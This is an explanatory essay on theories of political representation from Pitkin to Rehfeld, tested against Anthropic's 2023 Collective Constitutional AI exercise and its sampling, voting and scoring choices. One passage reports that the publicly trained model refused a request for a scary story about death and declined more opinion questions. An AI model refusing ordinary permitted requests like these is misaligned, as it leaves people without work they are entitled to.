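# Political representation after Hanna Pitkin, and critiques of public participation in AI

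## Pitkin's account of representation and a test case from AI

In political representation, one person or body stands, speaks or acts for others in political matters. Those others are called the constituency. Members of parliament are the most familiar representatives, but a union negotiator, a diplomat or a charity that speaks for refugees may also count, and theorists disagree about who qualifies. *The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the American political theorist Hanna Pitkin, gave what became the standard account. Jane Mansbridge, Michael Saward and Andrew Rehfeld have each revised it since.

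The theory is also relevant to participatory AI, which involves people beyond the developers in designing, training, evaluating or governing AI systems. In 2023, about a thousand Americans helped write the principles for an experimental chatbot. Exercises like this use the views of a few people to shape systems that may affect many more, most of whom never hear of the exercise. Whether the participants represent everyone else affected depends on what representation is.

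### Pitkin's views of representation

Pitkin analyzed representation by looking at how people use the word. To represent is, at root, to make present again, and each ordinary use of the word gives a different answer to the puzzle of how people can be present where they are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists the answers as formalistic, descriptive, symbolic and substantive.

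The formalistic view covers authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is the act or procedure that gives someone the right to represent others. A flat owner who cannot attend the residents' meeting signs a proxy form, and a neighbour may then vote in the owner's place. Accountability comes afterwards, when the represented can make a representative answer for what was done and can impose a sanction. The residents question their treasurer at the annual meeting and, if they dislike the answers, elect someone else. Pitkin objects that both leave out everything that happens in between. The proxy form gives the neighbour the right to vote but no standard for voting well.

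Descriptive representation is standing for a group by resembling it, as a sample resembles a population. A soup manufacturer relies on it when it tries a new recipe on two hundred shoppers matched to its customers by age and region. It is judged by how accurate the likeness is. Symbolic representation doesn't require likeness. The athlete who carries the flag at an Olympic opening ceremony stands for the whole country as long as the country accepts the athlete in that role.

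In substantive representation, the representative acts on behalf of the represented. A solicitor who negotiates a settlement for an injured client, for example, has to pursue the client's interest and deal with a client who can object. Pitkin thought this activity was central to representation. *The Representative Claim* (Saward 2006) starts from her definition of representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to ...". A solicitor who wins a good settlement while ignoring every letter from the client is not responsive. One who follows the client's instructions into a ruinous deal is responsive, but may not be acting in the client's interest.

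Pitkin is less clear about how the views fit together, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts as a weakness. She sometimes treated them as partial perspectives on a single structure and sometimes stressed that they conflict. For example, descriptive representation is in tension with accountability, because people can hardly be held accountable for what they are, only for what they did. She did show that many disputes about representatives arise because the parties apply different standards. If one side complains that a parliament does not look like the country and the other replies that voters chose it, both can be right.

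### Delegates and trustees

The oldest dispute about representation is over what representatives should do when they disagree with their constituents about what is best. A delegate follows the constituents' expressed wishes, while a trustee follows their own judgement. Writers usually associate the delegate with James Madison and the trustee with Edmund Burke, who told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a member who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them.

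Pitkin thought each side was partly right about what representation means. Her example is a man who attends a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with figures. Jones himself would panic and probably choose badly, but his stand-in has no duty to do the same, so representing Jones doesn't mean imitating him. The stand-in can do what Jones would want or what is good for Jones, and on Pitkin's definition he must serve Jones's interest without overriding his wishes. She expected interest and wishes to coincide most of the time. A representative persistently at odds with the represented has, on her account, stopped representing them, but within that limit she left room for many styles. Andeweg and Thomassen remark with some surprise that political scientists have nevertheless gone on sorting legislators into delegates and trustees. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies the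 same distinction to language models that make decisions or recommendations for people.

Both roles assume that someone can find out the constituency's interests, whether that means what people want, as the delegate must know, or what would be good for them, as the trustee must know. This was fairly easy for Burke because he believed in a small number of fixed, objective interests. Birmingham elected no members to Parliament, but Bristol's members represented the trading interest, which Birmingham shared. Pitkin calls such interests "unattached" because, for Burke, the agricultural interest exists apart from any farmer. The constituents in Pitkin's own account are modern people with several changing interests of their own, so it is much harder for a trustee to know what would be good for them. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* contains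 the objection that her theory relies crucially on objective interests, although she never adequately explains how to identify them.

### The standard account and its gaps

In the standard account that grew out of Pitkin's book, a representative is, roughly, someone whom the represented have authorised, who acts in their interest, and whom they can hold to account. Elections are the usual way to authorise representatives and hold them to account.

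This fits elected legislators best. It is much less useful for understanding the unelected advocacy groups, international organisations and corporate lobbyists that now speak for people or even draft their laws. Pitkin's account goes beyond individual politicians, since the abstract of her chapter *Political Representation* describes representation as a feature of the political system, but that system is still one with constituencies and seats.

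Pitkin's account also assumes that the group being represented already exists. Bristol's voters are listed before anyone stands for election there, so a theorist can ask straight away how well their MP serves them. No such list exists for "the marginalised" or "the public", and Saward argues that would-be representatives help to create the groups they speak for.

The remaining gap is logical. If authorisation and accountability make someone a representative, they cannot also distinguish legitimate representatives from illegitimate ones. Suppose a junta sends an envoy to a trade negotiation, and the other delegations bargain with the envoy and hold the country to the result. The standard account implies that nobody represented the country, when the natural complaint is that the envoy represented it without any right to. Rehfeld's alternative starts from whether the relevant audience, here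 the other delegations, accepts the person as a representative.

### Collective Constitutional AI

All three gaps matter for an exercise that the AI company Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input into AI. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, the "constitution", and a grader model picks whichever of two possible responses better fits a principle. Those choices guide the training. Anthropic's employees had curated the constitution in use, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) gives the company's "outsized role" in choosing values as the reason for asking other people. Huang, Liao and colleagues published the full method and results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

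The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 US adults, balanced to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The sample was not balanced on race, because the team depended on the company's demographic tools. A screening form limited the pool to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had produced confused and off-topic submissions. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That inference is generous, because many people who have heard of a product have neither read about it nor talked about it lately.

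Participants considered what rules a chatbot should follow, using a modified version of Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Participants did not discuss anything with one another, although Anthropic describes the process as online deliberation. Huang and colleagues list such discussion among the improvements they would make.

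The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria that the two organisations had set beforehand, and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements. It also removed some clear demands that changing the constitution could not meet, such as the demand that the AI report illegal activity.

To choose among the 275, the team used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, A and B, and each statement *s* received the score

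GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*),

where each term is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. The cut-off came out at 0.723. If both groups agreed at the same rate, that rate had to reach about 85%. A statement with 90% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller scores 0.54 and drops out, although nearly four participants in five favour it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the bar was a good deal higher than a majority, and it favoured statements to which hardly anyone objects. Among the principles that cleared it are instructions to choose the response that is "most acceptable" and the one with "the most good qualities". Two statements that failed would have set the common good above individual preferences and individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers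 had written both of those themselves, as seeds.

The team chose the cut-off for practical rather than democratic reasons. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the 95 top-scoring public statements, partly to keep the training comparable and partly because it knew that a text of that density worked. Four of the researchers, two from each organisation, then merged overlapping statements and rewrote each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished text had 75 principles. Anthropic conceded that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and was unsure whether it had made the right trade-off.

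About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public constitution emphasises objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more often describes behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. The team trained and compared two small models that differed only in their constitution.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model (Anthropic's constitution) |
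|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |
| Similarity to Americans' survey answers (OpinionQA) | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher for every political group |

Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, Huang and colleagues report a gap of 22 rating points in favour of the Standard model, which is only just statistically significant. But their table labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, so it is weak evidence either way. The survey result is surprising, because the model trained on principles from a sample of Americans gave answers slightly less like those of Americans than the Standard model did. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the principles on impartiality,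 which probably led the model to decline more questions of opinion.

Some of the public's wording seems to have affected the model's behaviour. The constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary", and the Public model refused a request for a scary story about death, while the Standard model wrote one. But the team had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) still listed adherence to individual principles as an open question. The constitution also did not rank its principles, and the researchers left the model to make the trade-off when two of them conflicted.

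Later designs include the one in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), where AI agents speak in a discussion as the "representative" of individual people. Much like delegates, they have no power to accept a proposal on anyone's behalf. The 2023 exercise remains a useful test because its organisers documented their choices fully and made a claim for it in the language of political theory. A December 2023 policy memo, also entitled *Collective Constitutional AI*, credits the method with increasing "representation, accountability, and transparency".

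The process was transparent, since the team published its data, its code and a list of its own doubtful decisions. The organisers also gave an account of what they had done, but accountability in Pitkin's sense is missing. They describe no vote by the participants on the finished text and no means by which the participants, or any other American, could have overturned it. Authorisation is missing too, because the 1,002 participants were selected through a survey company and a screening form.

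The claim to representation is strongest in the descriptive sense, but only for four characteristics and among people who already followed the subject. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, class the representative sample as descriptive representation in Pitkin's scheme, and warn that inclusion in a sample gives people no power over how others use the data. They describe the volunteer farmers who reported on local crops to the US Department of Agriculture. The department eventually replaced them with a random sample, which gave better figures but ended the farmers' ongoing relationship with the government.

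Substantive representation is harder to find. The instructions asked participants which rules they agreed with, not to consider anyone else's interest, so each could vote purely on their own account. The researchers were the ones who acted on others' behalf when they moderated, merged and reworded, and they tried to do so as faithful delegates of the voters. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that the input expresses the will of the US public as a whole, and say that a sample of Americans cannot speak for everyone whom language models affect. In what sense did these 1,002 people, or the 75 principles from their votes, represent anyone else?

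## Mansbridge's four forms of representation and Rehfeld's objection

Elections settle many questions of this kind, because legislators represent the districts that elected them. But legislators also act on guesses about the next election, follow convictions they held long before anyone voted for them, and speak for people in other districts. Researchers who studied the US Congress had documented all three practices by the end of the 20th century, but theories of good representation did not yet adequately account for them. In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), Jane Mansbridge, a political theorist at Harvard, set out to narrow this gap. She regards all three as legitimate ways to represent people, although none meets the test of accountability suited to politicians who make promises and keep them.

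Mansbridge calls the traditional model promissory and the newer ones anticipatory, gyroscopic and surrogate. These are relations rather than types of politician, so the same senator can keep a promise to the farmers in her state, vote her conscience on abortion and champion prisoners across the country.

### Promissory and anticipatory representation

In promissory representation, voters choose among candidates based on their promises. Mansbridge describes the relation by asking who has power over whom, and when. At the election (Time 1), voters try to control what the representative will do in office (Time 2). Knowt's *Rethinking Representation Notes*, a student summary of Mansbridge's paper, show this as an arrow from the voter to the representative. One of the paper's examples is the first President Bush, who promised not to raise taxes, raised them anyway and angered many voters.

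The standard here is whether the representative kept the promise. This is easy to apply, but it ties the representative to what voters wanted on polling day, even if those voters have since learned more and would now choose differently.

Anticipatory representation depends on the next election (Time 3). Many voters judge politicians on their record, so a politician in office (Time 2) tries to work out, often with the help of polls, what voters will approve of when they next vote. Influence therefore runs backwards, from the voter at Time 3 to the representative at Time 2, through the representative's beliefs about what voters will want. A broken promise need not count against an anticipatory representative if the voters have changed their minds in the meantime.

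The representative can also help to change voters' minds. Suppose a mayor introduces a charge for driving into the city centre. Most voters oppose it, but three years later most of them support it and re-elect the mayor. If they changed their minds because they saw the traffic figures and heard the arguments, the mayor has educated them. If the mayor's office hid figures showing that journeys had become slower, the mayor has manipulated them, and their approval is worth very little. Policy matches opinion equally well in both cases, so we can't judge from the match whether the mayor represented the voters well. Mansbridge therefore judges anticipatory representation by the quality of communication between representatives and voters from one election to the next.

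Education is often hard to tell from manipulation, because there may be no earlier, uninfluenced preference to compare with the new one. The political theorist Lisa Disch (2011) starts from research showing that people's preferences depend on context. Many scholars find this troubling, since they expect good representatives to respond to preferences that voters already have. Disch faults that expectation rather than the voters. In her view, representation mobilises people and helps to form their preferences. Its legitimacy depends on the reflexivity of the whole system, which is roughly how far people can notice and contest how politicians shape their views. In the mayor's case, one would ask whether newspapers and opponents had a real chance to dispute the official story. Hiding the figures would still be wrong, but nobody would need to know what voters "really" wanted all along to judge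 the case.

### Gyroscopic representation

Gyroscopic representatives decide what to do by consulting their own principles, common sense and ideas about people's interests. They are named after the gyroscope, a spinning wheel that keeps its direction when whatever carries it tilts. Voters choose someone who already shares their aims and then leave that person alone.

Mansbridge (2005) argues in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* that, in the pure case, voters have power over the political system but not over the representative. They use that power on election day, when they change what the legislature does by changing who sits in it. Mansbridge compares this to winning a race by picking a horse that wants to run, rather than relying on the whip.

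She backs the comparison with a 1971 psychological experiment in which people solved three-dimensional puzzles over three sessions. The experimenter paid some of them in the second session. In the third, with the experimenter out of the room, those who had been paid solved fewer puzzles than the others. Solving puzzles is very different from serving in a parliament, and politicians have stronger reasons to do their jobs than the subjects had to finish a puzzle. Still, the result gives some support to her narrower point that monitoring and sanctions can reduce motivation.

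Mansbridge thinks that Burke's trustee is only one kind of gyroscopic representative, and the least democratic kind. A trustee supposedly knows better than the constituents and serves the whole nation, but other gyroscopic representatives may be "just like" their constituents and need not serve the nation. In her example, voters who selfishly want benefits for one group choose a representative who always votes for those benefits.

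Mansbridge proposes two standards for the gyroscopic form. The whole system should support good deliberation at election time, so that voters know whom they are choosing, and voters should be able to keep or replace a representative fairly easily. Term limits fail the second standard because they force out people whom voters want to keep, and the privileges of incumbents fail it because they make bad choices hard to undo. If voters chose well initially, she sees nothing undemocratic in a representative who stays until retirement.

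Voters have to get this information from somewhere, but Mansbridge argues in the same article that election campaigns are poor at providing it. The 2004 US presidential campaign cost 718 million dollars and, in her judgement, left citizens not much better informed. She accepts that this is the crucial problem for gyroscopic representation. A voter who misjudges a candidate's convictions may help elect a representative who acts for years on convictions the voter did not intend to support.

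Mansbridge therefore wants representatives to keep explaining themselves after the election. In what she calls narrative accountability, they give reasons for what they did, much as the US Supreme Court publishes its opinions. In deliberative accountability, constituents can also question them and respond. She suggests that a citizens' petition could force the officials behind an unpopular policy to face a public hearing, or trigger an assembly of randomly selected citizens on the subject. Neither form includes a sanction, so both fall short of accountability in Pitkin's sense. Mansbridge would keep some sanctions in the background, mainly to stop a system that relies on good motives from breaking down.

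### Surrogate representation

Mansbridge uses the term "surrogate representation" for representing people with whom one has no electoral tie. Barney Frank, an openly gay congressman from Massachusetts, spoke for gay people across the United States, most of whom could not vote for or against him. Burke had earlier described something similar when he held that Bristol's members of Parliament also represented Birmingham.

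Surrogate constituents usually have no power over their representative, who responds to a sense of responsibility for them that often comes from shared experience or conviction. The exception is people who gain some influence by giving money to campaigns in other districts. Wealthy people can buy much more of this influence than others, which is hard to reconcile with political equality.

Since there is no vote or promise between surrogates and their constituents, it makes little sense to ask whether an individual surrogate has kept faith with them. Mansbridge instead judges the legislature as a whole, by standards that depend on what it is doing.

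When interests conflict and a vote has to settle the matter, each side should have legislators in proportion to its numbers. If tenants are a third of the population and landlords a twentieth, a legislature with many landlords and hardly any tenants has failed the tenants, even if each member serves their own district faithfully.

When legislators deliberate, the aim is to bring every relevant perspective into the discussion, and the number of legislators who offer each one matters less. One wheelchair user on a transport committee can explain why a new station platform won't work, and a second who makes the same point adds little. But Mansbridge (1999) points out in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* that a disadvantaged group may need several representatives before others take its views seriously. She adds that members of a group disagree among themselves, so a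 single Black legislator can't convey the range of opinion among Black Americans.

The same article explains when it helps for representatives to resemble the people they represent. It helps, for example, when a group has good reason to distrust outsiders, or when interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that an issue is too new for parties to have taken clear positions on it. In the second case, voters can't choose a representative by platform, but someone who has lived as they have is more likely to react as they would.

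### Systemic, deliberative and plural standards

Mansbridge describes the standards for the three newer forms as systemic, deliberative and plural. They are systemic because they apply to a whole set of institutions, whereas the test for a promise is dyadic, concerning only the representative and the constituents. Studying one legislator cannot show whether tenants have enough surrogates, and finding out whether voters have learned anything between elections requires looking at parties and the press.

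Almost all of the standards are deliberative, meaning they concern how well people inform and persuade each other. The main exception is the rule that conflicting interests should have proportional numbers in the legislature, which is aggregative because it concerns how accurately the system adds up people's preferences.

Mansbridge's criteria for good representation are plural because no single test covers every form. A mayor who promised never to introduce a driving charge and then did so has failed as a promissory representative, but may have done well as an anticipatory one if properly informed voters came to approve. This seems to describe accurately how people judge politicians. The drawback is that a politician who fails one test can usually point to another.

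### Rehfeld's eight types

In *Representation Rethought* (2009), the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld objected that theorists, including Mansbridge, used categories that combined several distinctions. His main example is the contrast between delegates and trustees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds three distinctions within it. Lawmakers can aim at the good of everyone or of only some people, rely on their own judgement or someone else's, and be more or less responsive to sanctions, usually the loss of the next election.

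If each of the three distinctions has two sides, there are eight types. Suppose a councillor has to vote on building a waste incinerator in her ward.

| Aims at the good of | Relies on the judgement of | Responds to sanctions | The councillor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city | Herself | Less | Works out what is best for the city and ignores the next election |
| The city | Herself | More | Works out what is best for the city, with an eye on re-election |
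| The city | Residents | Less | Asks residents what is best for the city and follows them out of duty |
| The city | Residents | More | Asks residents what is best for the city and follows them to keep her seat |
| The ward | Herself | Less | Works out what is best for the ward and ignores the next election |
| The ward | Herself | More | Works out what is best for the ward, with an eye on re-election |
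| The ward | Residents | Less | Asks residents what is best for the ward and follows them out of duty |
| The ward | Residents | More | Asks residents what is best for the ward and follows them to keep her seat |

The top row is the classic trustee and the bottom row is the classic delegate. They differ in all three respects, so someone who calls a politician a trustee could mean any of the three, and the old contrast leaves out the six types in between. For example, two researchers could agree on every fact about a councillor who ignores the next election and decides for herself what is best for her ward, yet one could call her a trustee because she uses her own judgement and the other a delegate because she serves local interests.

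The gyroscopic representative covers two of the eight types, since such a person relies on their own judgement and responds little to sanctions, whether they aim at the good of the city or of the ward. Mansbridge had already left this aim open in 2005, so this part of Rehfeld's criticism applies more strongly to the trustee than to the gyroscopic representative. But her category still combines independent judgement with indifference to sanctions, and a representative can have one without the other. For example, a councillor may think hard for herself and also badly want to be re-elected.

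Rehfeld also makes a more radical claim, that the three distinctions are not really about representation, because they apply to judges, civil servants and anyone else whose decisions affect other people. In *Democratic Lawmaking and Political Representation*, Rehfeld concludes that being a representative brings no special ethics. Representatives deciding how to vote on a law face the familiar conflict between democratic authority (doing what the people have decided) and substantive justice (doing what is right). If the ward's residents want to send the incinerator to a poorer neighbourhood that has no way to resist, the councillor has a moral problem, but an unelected planning official making the same decision would have much the same one.

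### Mansbridge's reply

In 2011, Mansbridge replied by proposing to replace the trustee with a "selection model", in which voters select, and when necessary replace, gyroscopic representatives. These representatives are relatively self-reliant in judgement and relatively unresponsive to sanctions, so her model combines two traits that Rehfeld wanted to separate.

Her earlier work on the model gives a reason for keeping them together. In economics, a principal is someone who gets another person, the agent, to act for them. In the standard theory, their interests are assumed to conflict, so the principal has to monitor the agent and reward or punish them. Mansbridge's model applies when the agent already wants what the principal wants and the principal has good evidence of this. The principal should then focus on choosing the agent and supervise much less. Instructions and threats add little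 under these conditions, which would explain why self-reliance and indifference to sanctions so often appear in the same person.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that none of Mansbridge's three newer forms should count as a principal-agent relation. This is true of surrogate representation, but it doesn't fit the gyroscopic form as she later described it, and anticipatory representatives clearly have reason to fear voters. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Jane J. Mansbridge* explains that voters will occasionally remove a gyroscopic representative in favour of someone who does the job better or is closer to their preferences. They do so to find a better match rather than to frighten the next representative into obedience.

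Her reply also examined how representatives' beliefs about the world interact with their views about what they ought to represent. This complicates Rehfeld's distinction between aims. A legislator from a car-making town who believes that whatever helps the car industry helps the country will not notice any choice between serving the town and serving the country.

Above all, Mansbridge argued for a more relational and systematic approach. Rehfeld's eight types describe one decision-maker at a time, so they miss parts of surrogate representation. Barney Frank could fit several of the types, but classifying him that way would not show that he spoke for people in Texas, or whether those people had enough legislators like him. Felipe Rey later developed this side of her work. In *Representation Reset*, Rey (2023) traces his book *The Representative System* to reading a passage by Mansbridge about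 citizens' place in "the larger representative system".

Rehfeld's rejoinder, *The Concepts of Representation*, came out the same year and defended separating the components. He has a good argument in the case of the selection model, which joins self-reliance and indifference to sanctions by definition. The two may usually occur together, but that is for research to establish, and a category that assumes it makes exceptions harder to find.

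Some of this disagreement comes from a difference in purpose. Rehfeld's distinctions work better for classifying the votes of individual legislators, while judging whether a parliament as a whole serves tenants or gay citizens requires something like Mansbridge's standards. Using each for its own purpose still doesn't settle whether being a representative brings duties of its own. Pitkin built such duties into her definition, and Mansbridge gives each form of representation its own standard. Rehfeld separates the question of what makes someone a representative from the question of how that person ought to decide.

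### Surrogates for the public

Mansbridge developed her forms for legislators, and Huang and colleagues do not use them, so they apply only loosely to Collective Constitutional AI. Its participants made no promises and faced no voters, which rules out promissory and anticipatory representation. They followed their own convictions, but they were not gyroscopic representatives because the public had not selected them for those convictions. Surrogate representation fits better because it needs no electoral tie. But Frank knew that he was speaking for gay people elsewhere, whereas the organisers asked participants only for their own views. At most, the 1,002 people were surrogates as a group. Their sample came fairly close to proportional numbers on the four characteristics the organisers balanced. However, the scoring rule gave the two opinion groups equal weight whatever their size and tended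 to drop statements on which they disagreed, so proportional numbers did not give proportional power over conflicts. The exercise had a better chance of meeting the standard for perspectives. Participants could add their own statements, and a varied panel is especially useful for a very uncrystallized issue like rules for chatbots. But they never talked to one another, so anyone who saw a problem the others had missed could only submit a statement and hope that both groups voted for it. Discussion among participants, and deliberate recruitment of people whom the screening form kept out, would bring a later exercise closer to that standard.

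## Saward and Rehfeld on what makes someone a representative

Barney Frank had no electoral tie to gay people in Texas, but he did hold an elected seat. The singer Bono held no seat in 2004, when he announced that he represented many people in Africa "who have no voice at all". He said they hadn't asked him to, but he hoped they were glad. On the standard account he was mistaken, because they had not authorised him and could not hold him to account. Yet Western politicians met him and listened to his views on African poverty. Saward's *What's going on in representation?* treats Bono's remark as a claim that starts a process, since other people may accept or reject it. On Rehfeld's theory, Bono was a representative if the relevant audience recognised him as one under its own rule.

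### Saward's representative claim

Saward set out his theory in the 2006 article and expanded it into a 2010 book of the same title. A representative claim is a claim that someone or something stands for a group. It has five roles. A maker presents an audience with a subject, which stands for an object that is related to a referent.

Saward's recurring example is a member of parliament (MP) who offers herself to her constituency as the embodiment of its interests. She is both the maker and the subject, and her constituents are the audience. The object is the constituency as she portrays it, perhaps as a town of hard-working families who fear for their hospital. The referent is the town itself, including the students and retired people she leaves out. Saward compares the object to a Rembrandt self-portrait, which is a picture of Rembrandt, not Rembrandt himself.

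The portrait affects who looks like a good representative. A former nurse seems the natural choice if voters accept that they are worried above all about the hospital, but not if they come to see themselves as overtaxed shopkeepers. Saward therefore thinks that arguments about delegates and trustees start too late, after representatives have already done much to define the interests in dispute.

A party may be the maker of the claim and the MP only its subject, and the intended audience may be the government rather than the voters. Saward also includes a lecturer who privately thinks of himself as representing his students' interests, which makes him maker, subject and audience at once.

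Claims often fail. In the 2005 British election the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the British as deeply concerned about immigration, but Saward thought much of the audience did not accept this portrayal. He concludes that no claim ever fully succeeds, and that strictly speaking there are only claims and their receptions. This seems too strong for elected politicians, because an MP can vote on laws in her constituency's name for five years no matter how poorly her portrayal of it is received.

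### Audience-creation, reading back and silencing

Saward identifies three effects that claims can have on the people they describe. Suppose a campaigner starts to speak for "the renters of this city", many of whom have never thought of themselves as a group. She tells them that they are one, that they share certain grievances and that she is the person to voice them. If some of them begin to listen as renters, she has created an audience.

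They may also dispute what she tells them, which Saward calls reading back. His example is "who are you to tell me what I want?" A renter who likes moving every year might object to a campaign for ten-year leases. Makers usually try to prevent this, but Saward thinks no claim is safe from it.

A claim silences the people it describes when others accept it as a substitute for hearing from them. The city council invites the campaigner to its hearings and sees no need to hear from renters as well. But Saward points out that people need an identity before anyone can silence them by claiming to represent it, and that they can later use that identity to dissent. The renter who likes moving can now complain to the council *as a renter* whom the campaigner has misrepresented.

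Bono's claim may have drawn attention to people whom Western governments would otherwise have ignored, but it may also have drowned out Africans who could have spoken for themselves. *Making representations*, a commentary on Saward's book, argues that he should have done more than hope the people he claimed to represent were glad. He should first have asked whether they needed him, then considered helping them to speak for themselves. He should have gone on representing them only if that proved impossible, and then he should have tried to find out whether they liked how he portrayed them.

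### The test of democratic legitimacy

The politicians who listened to Bono were not the people he claimed to represent, so their acceptance could make his claim effective without making it democratic. In Saward's 2010 book, a claim is democratically legitimate if the appropriate constituency accepts it under suitable conditions. In *Making Representations*, a later conference paper, he insists that theorists cannot judge this for citizens. Theorists can study the conditions in which people accept a claim, including who has power over whom, but only the citizens' own acceptance makes it legitimate.

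Guasti and Geissel (2019), in *Saward's Concept of the Representative Claim Revisited*, show how much the two kinds of acceptance can differ. The German government treats the German Farmers' Association as the voice of farmers, but some farmers reject it and campaign for more sustainable farming themselves. Guasti and Geissel also studied an elected council that speaks for foreign residents of Frankfurt. The city rejected 50 of its requests and accepted 16, and turnout at the council's 2015 election was 6.2%. They infer that most foreign residents don't support the council. But people abstain for many reasons, so low turnout is much better evidence that a constituency has not accepted a claim than that it has rejected one.

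A deeper objection is that the test looks circular. If the campaigner persuades renters that they want a rent cap, and they then endorse her to fight for it, their approval can't show that she serves interests they had all along. Hayat (2019) argues in *Representation as Proposition* that older theories could at least judge a representative by comparison with a group that existed beforehand. As a constructivist, Saward thinks representation helps create what it represents, so he can't use that comparison. Hayat finds his framework useful for describing claims but not for deciding which are democratic, and proposes inclusiveness as a criterion instead. *Representation as claims-making* (2010) makes a related complaint, that by emphasizing performance Saward risks losing sight of responsiveness.

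Saward replies that such critics assume a viewpoint outside the practices that produce representation, which nobody has. His conditions partly meet Hayat's demand, because approval means more if the renters heard from the campaigner's opponents and could have turned her down. However, somebody still has to say which conditions are good enough, and it is hard to see how theorists could do that without judging partly from outside those practices.

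### Fossen on acting for and portraying as

The philosopher Thomas Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019), traces part of the trouble to an ambiguity in the word "represent". He gives two sentences about a trial:

- The lawyer represents her client before the court.
- In her closing statement, the lawyer represents her client as an innocent bystander.

In the first sentence, she acts for him, and the relation has two terms (*x* represents *y*). In the second, her statement portrays him, and the relation has three (*x* represents *y* as *z*). A prosecutor who represents the same man as a murderer also portrays him but does not act for him.

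Saward's five roles fit the first sentence well but not the second, because "object" has to cover both the client and the innocent bystander. Fossen therefore adds a "characterisation", which is how the claim portrays its referent. In the second sentence, the client is the referent, "an innocent bystander" is the characterisation, and the object is the two together.

This also clears up a dispute about the referent. *Making representations* treats the referent as unnecessary metaphysics, since Saward only needs people to be able to interpret the same object in rival ways. For Fossen, the referent is simply whatever a claim is about, and two portrayals can't conflict without one. It need not exist, since critics can disagree about the fictional Sancho Panza as long as they mean the same character.

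Once the two senses are distinguished, the represented can exist before a claim and still be shaped by it. The renters existed before the campaigner described them, and her description may then change what they want. Fossen thinks Pitkin's demand for responsiveness also still holds. Constructivists usually take it to mean that influence must run only from the represented to the representative, which is clearly false. Fossen takes it to mean that the campaigner must justify her actions to renters in terms of *their* interests, while they have no such duty to her. If she carries on regardless of their objections, she isn't genuinely representing them, wherever their wishes came from.

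This is a good answer to the charge that constructivists must give up responsiveness, and it makes criticism more precise. When a pensioners' spokesman says that the elderly deserve their pensions and that the government must not raise the retirement age, an opponent can deny that he speaks for the elderly, dispute how he portrays them or argue against his policy, and none of these objections depends on the others. This answer doesn't settle whether a rent cap is good for renters, and Fossen gives neither side final authority on that question.

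### Rehfeld's general theory

Rehfeld's *Towards a General Theory of Political Representation* (2006) starts from cases that democratic theories handle badly. One is a delegate to the World Trade Organization from Libya, which was then a dictatorship. Libyans did not choose the delegate in a free election, cannot remove him and may get nothing from what he negotiates. Other delegations still bargain with him as Libya's representative.

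Rehfeld's explanation is that the relevant audience is the WTO, which accepts whomever a country's government sends. This is its rule of recognition, the rule an audience uses to decide who counts as a group's representative. Such a rule covers who may choose, who is eligible and how they must be chosen. In the Libyan case, the government simply appoints the representative. For a seat in a democratic parliament, the rule normally requires voters to choose among eligible candidates in an election. Democratic representation is the special case in which the audience uses a democratic rule.

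The relevant audience depends on what the representative is supposed to do. Libyan exiles may refuse to recognise the delegate, but he doesn't have to negotiate tariffs with them. Similarly, the US House of Representatives judges the elections of its own members. In 1985 it refused to seat the Republican whom Indiana had certified as the winner in one district, held its own recount, which the Democrat won by four votes, and seated him instead. Republicans were furious, but the Democrat voted on the district's behalf in the House from then on.

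Rehfeld's necessary and sufficient conditions are therefore as follows. There must be someone or something to represent and a function for which a representative stands in for it, and the audience relevant to that function must use its rule to recognise a particular person as the representative. On one reading of Rehfeld, which Wendy Salkin adopts, that person must also accept the position. The representative need not be authorised by the represented, be subject to their sanctions or act in their interest, and the rule need not be just.

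Rehfeld holds that calling someone a representative doesn't imply approval, so we can still call Libya's delegate an illegitimate one. This is his answer to the objection, which many readers will raise, that his theory makes dictators' envoys respectable. He gives much the same answer to the complaint that it leaves out acting for others. Serving people's interests and answering to them are standards for judging representatives, and someone who fails them is a bad or undemocratic representative. If critics worry that any group of admirers could turn its favourite into a representative, he can reply that the function limits whose recognition counts.

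That last reply works better for the WTO than for Bono. Trade talks have a definite function and written rules about who may take part. Bono's function is much less clear, so it is also unclear whether the relevant audience was governments, newspapers or his fans.

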